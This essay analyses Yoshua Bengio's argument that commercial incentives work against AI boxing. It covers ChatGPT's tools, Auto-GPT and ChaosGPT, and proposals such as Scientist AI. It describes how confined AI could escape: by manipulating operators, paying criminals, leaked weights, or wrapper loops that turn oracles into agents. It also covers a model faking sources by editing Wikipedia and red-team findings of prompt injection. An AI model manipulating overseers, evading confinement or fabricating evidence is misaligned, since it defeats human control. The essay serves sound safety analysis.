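# Yoshua Bengio's argument that commercial incentives work against AI boxing

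## Bengio's argument against relying on an air gap

AI boxing, or confinement, means restricting an AI system's contact with the outside world so that it can act there only through channels its operators control. Boxing is appealing because it does not depend on the system having good goals. Even a system that aimed to cause harm could do little while the box held. Some boxes are stricter than others: a developer (a company or group that trains or releases AI models) might let a system reach a few approved websites, or might keep it on a machine with no network connection.

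A machine cut off in that way is behind an air gap. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a definition from a discussion among security engineers, in which the two systems have no physical connection and people move data between them by hand. The glossary entry *logical perimeter*, from the US standards agency NIST, places the air gap at the point where a person with the right authority reviews what comes out of the system. Both definitions have a person handling or reviewing the data, and Yoshua Bengio's doubts about air-gapping AI begin with that person's role.

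Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who founded the research institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. He used to think that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, was between 20 and 100 years away. In June 2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

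### Six sentences on air gapping

The FAQ is a dialogue between Bengio, who worries about very dangerous AI, and a sceptic who thinks nobody should. The sceptic's eleventh question is whether an air gap would stop an AI system from acting directly in the world. Bengio's six-sentence answer raises several objections.

Bengio begins by granting that a lot of thought has gone into solutions like the air gap and that it might be one of a range of mitigating measures, though he sees none of them as a complete solution. So he objects to relying on an air gap but not to using one.

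He then argues that operators still need some kind of dialogue with the system, or there would be no point in running it, and that the system can influence them through that dialogue. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he suggests that an AI could build a manipulative emotional bond with someone or pay for what it wanted, and that organised crime might carry out a well-paid job without knowing that the client was an AI. A boxed system can try this only on its operators, while a public chatbot can try it on everyone who uses it. Bengio points out that the chatbot would need to convince only a tiny fraction of its users (with 100 million users, one in a million is a hundred people).

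Bengio makes the economic claim in a single sentence, saying that by default "companies are incentivized to deploy their systems widely, to reap profits". Deployment here means use of a model by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that made it. Bengio doesn't estimate what confinement would cost a company, but he gives two examples. He says "the ship has sailed" with ChatGPT, since hundreds of millions of people were using the interface (in another answer he says over 100 million). Other people were letting Auto-GPT, a program that turned OpenAI's chatbot into a system pursuing goals of its own, act independently on the internet.

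ChatGPT's popularity shows a developer opening a channel to a vast number of people, which matters if the worry is persuasion. Auto-GPT shows outsiders giving a model the means to act, which its developer may not have intended. Neither example shows what a company would do with a system it feared. Bengio writes that ChatGPT used in this way was not yet dangerous, because it was not smarter than people, and a company gives up very little safety by failing to box a harmless product. The examples are better evidence that companies had made a habit of wide access. They had built a business on it before the dangerous systems arrived, and each new model would become part of that business.

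Bengio argues that an air gap protects nobody if the system's code and parameters (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) leak or are stolen, because whoever holds the copy can run it without a box. Bad actors would also have to follow the same security procedures as everyone else, which they are unlikely to do. For Bengio, this "speaks for strong public policies", including international ones.

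Engineers have had similar doubts about air gaps in industrial plants. A column in Communications of the ACM on the computers that run these plants treats the belief that operators can truly isolate critical systems as a myth. Nobody expects those computers to persuade people to release them, as an AI might, so if anything the column understates the difficulty of isolating an AI.

### Why competition would favour less confined systems

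Bengio says little about the economics in the FAQ. He gives more of the reasoning in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the month before, in which he asks how a "potentially rogue AI" might come about. He defines this as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The essay does not discuss boxing, but it explains why a company might want a system that boxing would rule out.

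Bengio writes that firms "competing ferociously for market share" may find that giving AI systems more autonomy and agency makes them stronger. These systems could be dangerous even if no one in the firm wants a dangerous product, because an autonomous system with a harmless goal may adopt harmful subgoals to achieve it.

Bengio then describes a slower process that would lead to autonomous systems even if no firm set out to build them. Thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI programs and to the instructions they run on. People keep the versions that perform better and share how they made them. Since a system that can act can also gather information and learn faster, he expects this selection to favour autonomy, much as biological evolution favoured intelligence. The argument depends mainly on the uncertain empirical assumption that systems that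 perform better will also be more autonomous. Some customers may prefer a tool that does less but does it predictably, and in that part of the market selection would favour less autonomy.

The essay also discusses corporations at length, mainly as an analogy for misaligned AI. Society wants companies to supply useful goods and services without doing harm. That is hard to specify, so society gives them the measurable goal of maximising profit while respecting the law. Profit works reasonably well as a proxy for social value until a company finds a way to increase its profit without increasing social value. Bengio's example is a firm that pollutes and pays the fine because the fine is smaller than the profit from polluting. Near the end, he turns to AI companies directly. He writes that the competitive nature of capitalism is itself a possible source of careless AI design, and that a better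 economic system would need enough "incentives and penalties" to offset the advantage that autonomous AI gives to firms.

The missing link between the two texts is that a system behind an air gap cannot act freely on the internet. A company that strictly confines its system therefore gives up the profit it could make from the system's autonomy.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the essay and the FAQ support an argument that runs roughly as follows. The wording and the numbering are a reconstruction.

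1. Competing developers decide how to release a system mainly by what it will earn them.
2. A system that reaches more people and can do more on its own earns more than a confined one.
3. Most of the harm that an unconfined system might do would fall on people outside the company.
4. No law, penalty or agreement makes up the difference.
5. Operators have to communicate with a confined system, and it can influence them.
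6. Code and parameters can leak, and thieves can steal them.
7. Some people will ignore safety procedures whatever everyone else does.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that developers will not confine their systems by default. This is the commercial-incentives argument. Premise 3 is only implicit in the FAQ and comes from the pollution example. Premises 5 and 6 are technical, and either is enough to show that a box can fail even when a developer builds it in good faith. Premise 7 is about coverage. If nine developers out of ten use a good box, the tenth developer's system is still not confined by it.

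The prediction that companies won't box their AI systems and the technical claim that boxes can fail both imply that boxing won't work, but either can be true without the other. If engineers built a perfect box, with operators nobody could persuade and parameters nobody could copy, premises 5 and 6 would be false. The prediction could still hold, because the box would keep the product away from paying customers. If every company confined its systems out of caution, the prediction would be wrong, but a clever enough system might still persuade an operator to let it out. Better security engineering helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't help a firm that loses money by boxing its system.

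The prediction also covers only what happens "by default", so a developer that gave up sales to confine a system when nothing compelled it to would be a counterexample. Confinement required by law does not count against the prediction, because premise 4 no longer holds in that case.

The same incentives may persist after release. When the sceptic in the FAQ suggests unplugging a dangerous system, Bengio lists resistance from people who have come to depend on its services as one of the obstacles. A company could find it much harder to box a system again after release than to keep it boxed from the start.

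### An illustration with two developers

This example shows how premises 1 to 4 fit together. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to confine a new system or deploy it widely. The profit figures are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | B confines | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A confines | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A deploys | A gets 5, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B confines, A gets 3 by confining and 5 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 1 by confining and 2 by deploying. So A does better by deploying, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both deploy and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by confining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bengio has the same structure in mind in the FAQ when he lists competition between companies, "leading to reduced safety for increased performance", among the cases where individual incentives and global welfare diverge for lack of coordination.

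If a government charges 2.5 for deploying, A's payoff of 5 from deploying falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by confining. Its payoff of 2 from deploying falls to minus 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets by confining. Confining is then A's better choice whatever the other developer does.

A penalty changes the developers' choices only if it is large enough. Deploying is worth an extra 2 to A when B confines and an extra 1 when B deploys. If the penalty is below 1, both developers still deploy and pay it, like the polluting firm. If it is 1.5, one developer deploys and keeps 3.5, the other confines and gets 1, and neither would gain by switching. Confining is the better choice regardless of what the other developer does only if the penalty is above 2. These penalties are expected values, so if the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to be 5 to produce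 an expected penalty of 2.5.

The example assumes much of what the argument has to establish, above all that confinement reduces revenue and that the harm falls on others. The table includes only the developers' profits. If an unconfined system would cost its own developer 2.5 on average, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, the calculation would be the same as with the penalty, and the developer would confine the system without any law. The assumption that the harm falls on others seems to be the weakest point in the prediction, because the more dangerous a system is, the more likely some of the damage is to reach the company that built it.

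A less obvious assumption, in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, is that the developers themselves do worse when both deploy than when both confine, perhaps because a price war cuts profits or an accident drives away everybody's customers. That gives them a reason to want a pact, even if neither trusts the other to keep it. If they received 4 each when both deployed, they would have no such reason, and only the public would lose. How much to expect from voluntary agreements depends partly on which case is closer to the truth, and Bengio's 2023 texts do not settle that. Real developers also choose repeatedly and watch one another, which makes cooperation easier than in the table, but there are more than two of them, which makes it harder.

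### What he asked governments to do

The competitive argument is much older than ChatGPT. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) held that competition would favour dangerous systems over ones weakened by strict built-in rules. He thought that laws against such machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first. By 2014, writers on confinement were warning that owners would be tempted to free a system that only answered questions. Bengio started from much the same pressure but concluded that governments had to change the incentives.

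In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to the US Senate on 25 July 2023, Bengio (2023) named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match what people intend, how capable it is, and how far its actions can reach. On the last factor, which is the closest to boxing, he asked for controls on the ability of highly capable systems to act in the world, "for example via the Internet or specialized tools". Such controls would make some confinement a legal duty rather than a commercial choice.

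Bengio's other proposals address other premises of the argument. To guard against leaks and theft, he wanted only licensed people and organisations to have access to the source code and trained parameters of the most advanced models. He wanted developers to register any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He called for mandatory standards with independent audits, and for criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He also listed liability among the incentives that might make owners act with care. Like the penalty in the example, it makes the developer bear some of the harm done to others. For countries that might not cooperate, he proposed a treaty and a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with trade barriers to push for compliance.

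The testimony doesn't specify how large any penalty should be or who would have to prove what. In December, Bengio (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. Systems would then stay off the market by default, the reverse of the default criticized in the FAQ. Bengio also wanted a regulator to hold an off-switch, partly because developers might be unwilling to turn off a dangerous system that brought them many short-term benefits.

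## ChatGPT's web browser, code interpreter and plugins

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could only write text, so it could affect the world only through people who read that text and acted on it. Less than four months later, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' software. Bengio cited ChatGPT mainly for its popularity, but these tools are a closer test of his argument because OpenAI chose to widen what its model could reach.

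### WebGPT and the burden of proof

OpenAI had already connected a language model to the web as a research project. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page, and had to reply with one command from a short list. It could send a search to Microsoft's Bing, click a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop browsing. The program ignored any other text the model wrote. After browsing, the model composed an answer from the passages it had quoted.

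Web access made the model more useful. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The browsing models also gave true answers more often than GPT-3 did without a browser on a test of common misconceptions.

Nakano and colleagues briefly discussed the risks of live web access, using the example of a model that could fill in forms. Such a model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning (which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score) would probably reinforce it, even if no human had ever demonstrated it.

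They judged the risk to be very low. The model could affect the outside world only by sending searches to Bing and following existing links, so it could not edit anything directly. They granted that a capable enough system might turn those small powers into larger ones, citing Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*, but GPT-3 seemed far too weak to do so.

This reasoning will stop holding as models improve, because the short list of commands protects people only while the model is too weak to get around it. Nakano and colleagues therefore proposed that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as they become more capable, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests, meant to catch a model exploiting its access early on, but didn't specify how much proof would be enough or who should judge it.

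### How the tools of March 2023 worked

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023) announced a web browser, a code interpreter and a system of plugins made by outside developers. It cites WebGPT as one of the inspirations for the browser and lists three of the WebGPT paper's authors, Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman, among its contributors.

ChatGPT's browser could send only GET requests, which ask a website for a page. Submitting a form usually takes a different kind of request, called POST, so ChatGPT could read about a flight but couldn't submit the airline's booking form. OpenAI said that this restriction reduced certain risks without eliminating them. A GET request can still send information out, because the address it requests can contain text. It can also change things on some sites. Under web standards, a GET request shouldn't do this, but some sites break the rule, so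 following a link can log a user out or delete a file.

The code interpreter let ChatGPT write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with temporary disk space, limited computing resources and a firewall that blocked internet access. A user could upload a file, have ChatGPT analyse it and download the result. Of the three tools, this was the closest to an air gap because a person carried the data in and out, although OpenAI's barrier was software rather than physical separation. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the sandbox less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that the company expected to revisit the decision.

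To create a ChatGPT plugin, an outside developer, such as a travel company, started with an API, an interface through which one program can send requests to another. The developer wrote a machine-readable description of the API and a short file called a manifest, which contained the plugin's name, an explanation for the model of what the plugin was for, and the location of the API description. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and ChatGPT included their documentation in the text given to the model at the start of the conversation.

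OpenAI's sample manifest describes a plugin that manages a to-do list. When a user asks ChatGPT to add an item, the model uses the documentation to identify the right plugin and write a request to it. ChatGPT sends the request to the developer's server, and the reply comes back to the model as text. Because the model needs no special training for each plugin, it is easy to extend what the model can do by adding more of them.

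Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier were among the companies that built the first plugins, and OpenAI listed booking flights and ordering food as possible uses. OpenAI had kept these transactions out of the browser, so ChatGPT couldn't fill in forms across the web, but it could make a booking through a company that had built an interface for it. The model is still confined, because it can make only the requests that the interface accepts. But the outside developer now decides which requests to accept, so the strength of the box depends partly on companies that make money from orders.

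### OpenAI's reasons and its red-team tests

OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. Its technical reasons were that a language model has only the information in its training data, which goes out of date, and can't carry out the instructions it writes. It added that web access would let the model cite sources, which would help users check its answers.

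The company also mentioned *GPTs are GPTs*, a working paper it had recently released, which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. This finding offers some support for premise 2 of the argument, that a system which can do more on its own earns more. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that tools like the plugins would raise the share of jobs potentially exposed to chatbots from 14% to 46%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*. The estimate concerns what the technology could do rather than what people would pay for, so it does not measure revenue. Still, it would have given a company that believed it a strong reason to connect its model to other software.

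Before the launch, OpenAI had staff and outside collaborators attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. They found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, misuse information sent to them, and carry out prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack works because a model receives instructions and information through the same channel. Every new source of text gives an attacker another place to hide instructions.

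OpenAI responded by restricting risky plugin behaviour and making it clearer to users when a plugin was running. It also released the tools gradually, starting with a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. A company indifferent to risk wouldn't have taken most of these precautions. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what test result would have led it to withhold the tools. By the WebGPT standard, OpenAI needed a stronger case for the safety of a more capable model with wider powers, but it published a list of precautions instead.

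### Did competition override caution?

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, objected in its newsletter soon after the launch. It described boxing as a prominent proposal for controlling advanced systems by restricting their output to written text, and said that plugins directly contradicted this proposal. Before plugins, a person had to step in for anything a chatbot wrote to become an action. The Center also pointed out that others could connect less safe models to the infrastructure built for ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse some harmful requests, but the same plugins would work for a model without that training.

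The objection is right about the direction of change but overstates how sharp the break with the past was. OpenAI's browser and code sandbox were both partial boxes. Under the strict definition, in which a boxed system produces only text, ChatGPT had already failed as a box in the way that mattered to Bengio, because anyone could talk to it.

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic gave its own language model access to Zapier, a service through which the model could take actions in more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI's decision had likely put pressure on Anthropic, and its newsletter discussed this under the heading "Competition overrules safety concerns".

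The timing is weak evidence for this. A week is very little time to agree on a connection with another company, build it and test it. Anthropic had probably begun the work earlier. If so, OpenAI's launch could have affected the release date but not the original decision, unless Anthropic had seen the launch coming. Zapier, whose business is linking apps, had also built one of the first ChatGPT plugins and presumably wanted to offer the same service to other AI developers. The two launches could have come a week apart simply because Zapier approached both companies. Settling the question would require dated plans or testimony from inside Anthropic.

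Bengio's argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's decision changed Anthropic's. In the example with two developers, both deploy even if each ignores the other. If OpenAI's decision did change Anthropic's, the situation was more hopeful than in that example, because Anthropic would have held back for as long as OpenAI did. An agreement might then have been enough to keep both models confined, provided each company could check that the other was complying. If Anthropic would have connected its model anyway, an agreement would have needed a penalty for breaking it.

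A month after the launch, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) made a broader complaint in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME. He listed what conventional wisdom says not to do with powerful AI in order to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The newsletter article *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* reproduces four items from the list: teaching the AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API and starting an arms race. According to the news site Futurism, Tegmark faulted the industry for doing the first three.

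These rules were for powerful AI, and it is debatable whether the ChatGPT of early 2023 qualified. Bengio himself wrote that year that it was not yet dangerous. OpenAI could therefore say that it had broken no rule because the rules didn't apply yet. But nobody had agreed on when they would start to apply, and by the time a model clearly counts as powerful, customers may have built their work around its internet access. The arms race mentioned in one of the rules may also explain why a developer would ignore the other three.

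### The safety case for web access

Another explanation for OpenAI's choices, unrelated to profit, is that some people who worked on AI safety thought keeping language models off the web was a poor way to make them safe.

Jacob Hilton, who jointly led the WebGPT project, considered the worry that this kind of research would let AI out of the box in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He took the worry seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that as systems become more capable, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm. Only heavy restrictions would therefore make a meaningful difference, and these would hamper research to a degree that is hard to justify. He preferred to assess the risks before each project and monitor the model, so that problems would show up while the stakes were low and organisations could practise dealing with them.

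Other researchers argued about WebGPT online in 2022, and one defender of the project went further than Hilton. He preferred weaker models that do more useful things to stronger models that make up for their lack of access with greater intelligence. If the danger comes mostly from intelligence, a weak model with a browser is safer than a much stronger model that can answer the same questions without one. A system clever enough to do serious damage through the web could probably do it another way, and if the developer confined it, a leak would be catastrophic.

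Critics replied that WebGPT set a bad precedent, though they didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser. They worried that the project would encourage others to train models by reinforcement learning on the open web, where actions can have permanent effects and are hard for people to supervise. They also rejected the claim that only heavy restrictions help, arguing that even a modest barrier makes it harder for a model to learn how the world works and how to manipulate people. If safety does require strong restrictions, they added, inconvenience to researchers is no reason to reject them.

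The two sides also disagreed about the size of the risk. The defender suggested that he would think differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from all of OpenAI's activities. A critic thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since the project was using perhaps 4% or 5% of the research staff. They differed largely because the defender was counting the harm WebGPT itself might do, which was close to nothing, while the critic included its influence on later research and on OpenAI's commercial success.

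The precedent argument matters most if there will be a period when AI systems can do serious damage but can't yet break out of a sandbox. Boxing would be very useful during that period, and a habit of open access would make developers less likely to use it. Hilton described this argument but didn't find it persuasive, though he was open to a better version. He did think people should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, which he saw as a bright line. The 2023 plugins came close to that line but didn't clearly cross it. Booking a table is a side effect, but the model could learn to use a plugin from its documentation, without training on real bookings.

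The weak point in the safety case is that it treats access and intelligence as substitutes, so a developer that gives its model a browser is supposed to accept a less capable model in return. The market doesn't enforce that trade. A company that wants the best product will combine its strongest model with as much access as it can safely sell. OpenAI did roughly this between 2021 and 2023, going from GPT-3 with a list of browser commands to GPT-4 with a browser, a code interpreter and a growing catalogue of plugins. The argument for weaker models with more access may well be correct as advice, but it doesn't describe what OpenAI did.

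### How the limits changed after 2023

OpenAI mostly loosened the limits of March 2023, with one early reversal. In July 2023, it switched browsing off for almost three months because ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce the full text of a page when a user asked for it. The company said it wanted to do right by content owners. It was therefore willing to withdraw a popular feature, but out of concern for publishers' rights rather than fear of what the model might do. In the spring of 2024, it replaced plugins with customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build themselves, which could also call outside services.

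The ban on filling in forms lasted a little longer. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, operated a browser on a remote computer and could click buttons, type into forms and work through a purchase. OpenAI designed it to ask the user's permission before taking a consequential step. This is a weaker limit than that of the 2023 browser, which had no means of submitting a form, because a user who has approved twenty harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Bengio's worry about a system influencing the people who operate it applies directly to this kind of safeguard.

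OpenAI moved more cautiously with code. When it launched Codex, a programming agent inside ChatGPT, in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked on a task. Within weeks OpenAI let users turn access on, but it left access off by default and warned them of the risks. More than two years after the original code interpreter, the company still regarded code with an internet connection as a special case.

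This supports the part of Bengio's argument about defaults. Users wanted connected systems, and OpenAI supplied them and removed restrictions that stood in the way of useful products. There is much less evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of caution. That would mean it released a tool it believed was too dangerous, and nothing it published about the 2023 launch suggests it believed this. Its red team found problems, but the company thought its safeguards dealt with them well enough for models of that strength. OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety judgement both favoured release, so the launch isn't evidence of which it would have followed if they had conflicted.

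## Auto-GPT and other programs that turned chatbots into agents

Bengio's second example is Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models act on the web. A programmer outside OpenAI, who goes by Significant Gravitas, released it a week after the company announced ChatGPT's plugins. Auto-GPT made a model work as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions through tools. The programmer posted a demo on 30 March 2023 and called it an "open-source experiment", according to DirectIndustry (2023).

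### How the loop works

Auto-GPT is a wrapper, a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the instructions in its outputs. The model itself still only reads and writes text. A user might ask Auto-GPT for a file listing the opening hours of three museums.

1. The user types in the goal.
2. Auto-GPT sends the model the goal and a list of commands, such as searching the web or writing a file, and asks for a plan and a next command.
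3. The model replies with a short plan and a command to search for the first museum's hours.
4. Auto-GPT shows the command to the user, who can approve it, reply with feedback or quit.
5. If the user approves, Auto-GPT runs the search and stores the result.
6. Auto-GPT sends the model the goal again, together with what it has stored, and asks for the next command.

The last four steps repeat until the model has found all three sets of hours, written the file and replied that the task is finished.

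Like Auto-GPT, the earlier WebGPT chose one command at a time, but its commands were only for browsing. Auto-GPT's guide, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, lists web searches, file storage and access to popular websites among the program's features. Users could also install add-ons that ran any Python code, and the guide warned that a malicious add-on could steal their API keys (the codes that give access to paid services).

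By default, the user approved each action, or a chosen number of actions in advance. A "continuous mode" removed the approval step, but the guide called it potentially dangerous and did not recommend it. For tasks with high security requirements, the guide advised running Auto-GPT on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one. The default setup had no such sandbox. Bengio's description of people letting Auto-GPT act independently on the internet is closer to continuous mode than to the default.

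### What Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT achieved in 2023

Auto-GPT attracted a lot of attention, and IT World Canada's *Significant Gravitas launches Auto-GPT* reported that people were calling it a first glimpse of artificial general intelligence. Programmers also began to improve it, and an early copy of the project, GitHub's *Auto-GPT*, records 1,240 sets of changes. This looks a lot like the selection process in Bengio's essay on rogue AI.

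The results were much less impressive. Some users said they had produced a recipe book with Auto-GPT, and traders were trying it on cryptocurrency. But the project's guide warned that it might not perform well in complex business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* reported that Auto-GPT and similar agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. These assessments were informal, not controlled tests, but a developer has little reason to understate what a new program can do, so the guide's warning is fairly credible.

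The best-known experiment was ChaosGPT, a modified Auto-GPT that ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its user gave it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It searched for information about nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research. Its total effect on the real world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*.

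Within weeks of getting a program that could pursue any goal, somebody used it to create ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do this, so it is no evidence that agents were dangerous in 2023, but it is some evidence that people will give agents harmful goals. Bengio wrote that ChaosGPT was "a joke for now" and asked what would happen in five or ten years.

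### From a safe oracle to an unsafe agent

Bengio draws a more general lesson from Auto-GPT in his eighth answer in the FAQ. The sceptic suggests that a superhuman AI would understand what people want, so telling it not to harm anyone should be enough. Bengio replies that an AI may understand what people want without doing it. He is quite confident, however, that developers could build superhuman oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. He thinks they would be useful and safe because they would have no goals, autonomy or wish to preserve themselves.

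Someone could write a wrapper that asks the oracle how to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers. The combined system would be an autonomous agent, even though the oracle had not changed. Bengio writes that Auto-GPT did this, using ChatGPT as the oracle. He concludes that a recipe for safe AI is not enough, and that society also has to minimise the risk of someone not following it.

Bengio's reassurance that ChatGPT was not yet smarter than people applies to the model, not the wrapper. Auto-GPT's users could choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a single option at startup. A wrapper that is harmless with a weak model may become dangerous with a strong one, without any new invention.

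Auto-GPT is a slightly imperfect example, because ChatGPT was never a pure oracle. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people liked, which may have made it easier to turn into an agent. But a wrapper can also make an agent out of an oracle that has no goals. It could list possible actions, query the oracle for the probability that each would achieve the goal, and carry out the most promising. If the estimates are 20%, 50% and 70%, the wrapper takes the third action, observes the result and queries the oracle again. The goal is in the wrapper, and better predictions from the oracle make the agent more effective.

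### How many holders have to comply

Bengio's conclusion depends on how hard it is to get everyone to follow the recipe. Suppose that 100 people or companies each hold a copy of a model that is dangerous unless confined, and each independently has a 99% chance of confining it. The probability that all of them do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one copy is unconfined, even though every holder is very reliable. For a 95% chance that every copy is confined, each holder would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

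This result depends heavily on the assumption that holders fail independently. Holders who use the same software or answer to the same inspector will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the probability that every copy is confined would rise to 99%, but a failure would release 100 copies at once. The average number of loose copies is one whether or not the failures are independent.

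Reducing the number of holders also helps. With one holder instead of 100, the chance of a loose copy falls from 63% to 1%. Bengio similarly notes at the start of the FAQ that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much.

Unlike in this example, Auto-GPT's users never held the model. They sent requests to OpenAI, which could refuse them or close an account. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control access for thousands of wrappers at once, if it is willing to turn paying customers away. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no one has that control, and the calculation applies in full.

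### From a hobby project to commercial products

Auto-GPT is therefore good evidence for premise 7, that some people will ignore safety procedures. It is weaker evidence for the premises about profit, because Significant Gravitas gave the program away and asked supporters to help with the costs if they could "spare a coffee". A law that removed all the profit from selling agents would probably not have prevented Auto-GPT.

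OpenAI made money from Auto-GPT because its users needed a paid account. At GPT-4's launch price of 3 cents per thousand tokens (pieces of words) of input, a request of 4,000 tokens cost 12 cents, so a task that took 50 such requests cost $6, not counting the charge for the replies. The guide warned users that the program was quite expensive to run. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to welcome wrappers, even though it hadn't written this one.

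The project also attracted investors, raising $12 million in October 2023. By the end of 2025, the largest AI companies were selling agents of their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity's web browser Comet. Developers had released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in 2024 and 2025. The index covers only widely used or commercially significant products that could act with limited supervision, so it can't show what share of all AI products are agents. But it shows that companies now sell the kind of program a hobbyist gave away in 2023, which supports premise 2 better than Auto-GPT itself does.

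Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only 9 of the 30 agents. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some of the other 21 may run in undocumented sandboxes. Still, a customer comparing these agents often couldn't tell whether they were confined.

The products also differ greatly in how confined they are. ChatGPT agent's command line has limited network access. Once a user starts a task, Comet carries it out without further approval, and the researchers found no documented containment beyond defences against prompt injection. Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, works mostly with a customer's internal databases and tools, which limits its effects on the outside world. HubSpot's customers presumably want an agent that updates sales records and have little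 use for one that browses the web freely. Some commercial agents will therefore be fairly confined without any law, but only to the extent that their customers' needs are narrow.

Individuals have also continued to build and run agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In early 2026, when the instructions came from its owner, it ran commands directly on that computer unless the owner had switched on a sandbox, so by default it could access much of what the owner could. Auto-GPT had treated virtual machines in much the same way three years earlier, but with far less capable models. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, so a hobby project had again attracted commercial interest.

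### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's alternative is to build powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a system is an agent if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (the range of actions open to it). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Boxing limits only affordances, whereas their proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no goals and very few affordances.

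A Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that might explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The second, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. Asked whether a drug will damage a patient's liver, it might return 20%. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as evidence that it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will let the system learn from human writing without imitating human motives.

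In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put its funding at $30 million.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper problem applies to Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers with outside software, and feed the results back in. This is the same loop Auto-GPT uses, but with a better source of answers. They propose a technical guardrail in which Scientist AI also estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate is above a set threshold. In the earlier example, the guardrail would keep the wrapper from taking the action with a 70% chance of success if the estimated probability of hurting someone was too high.

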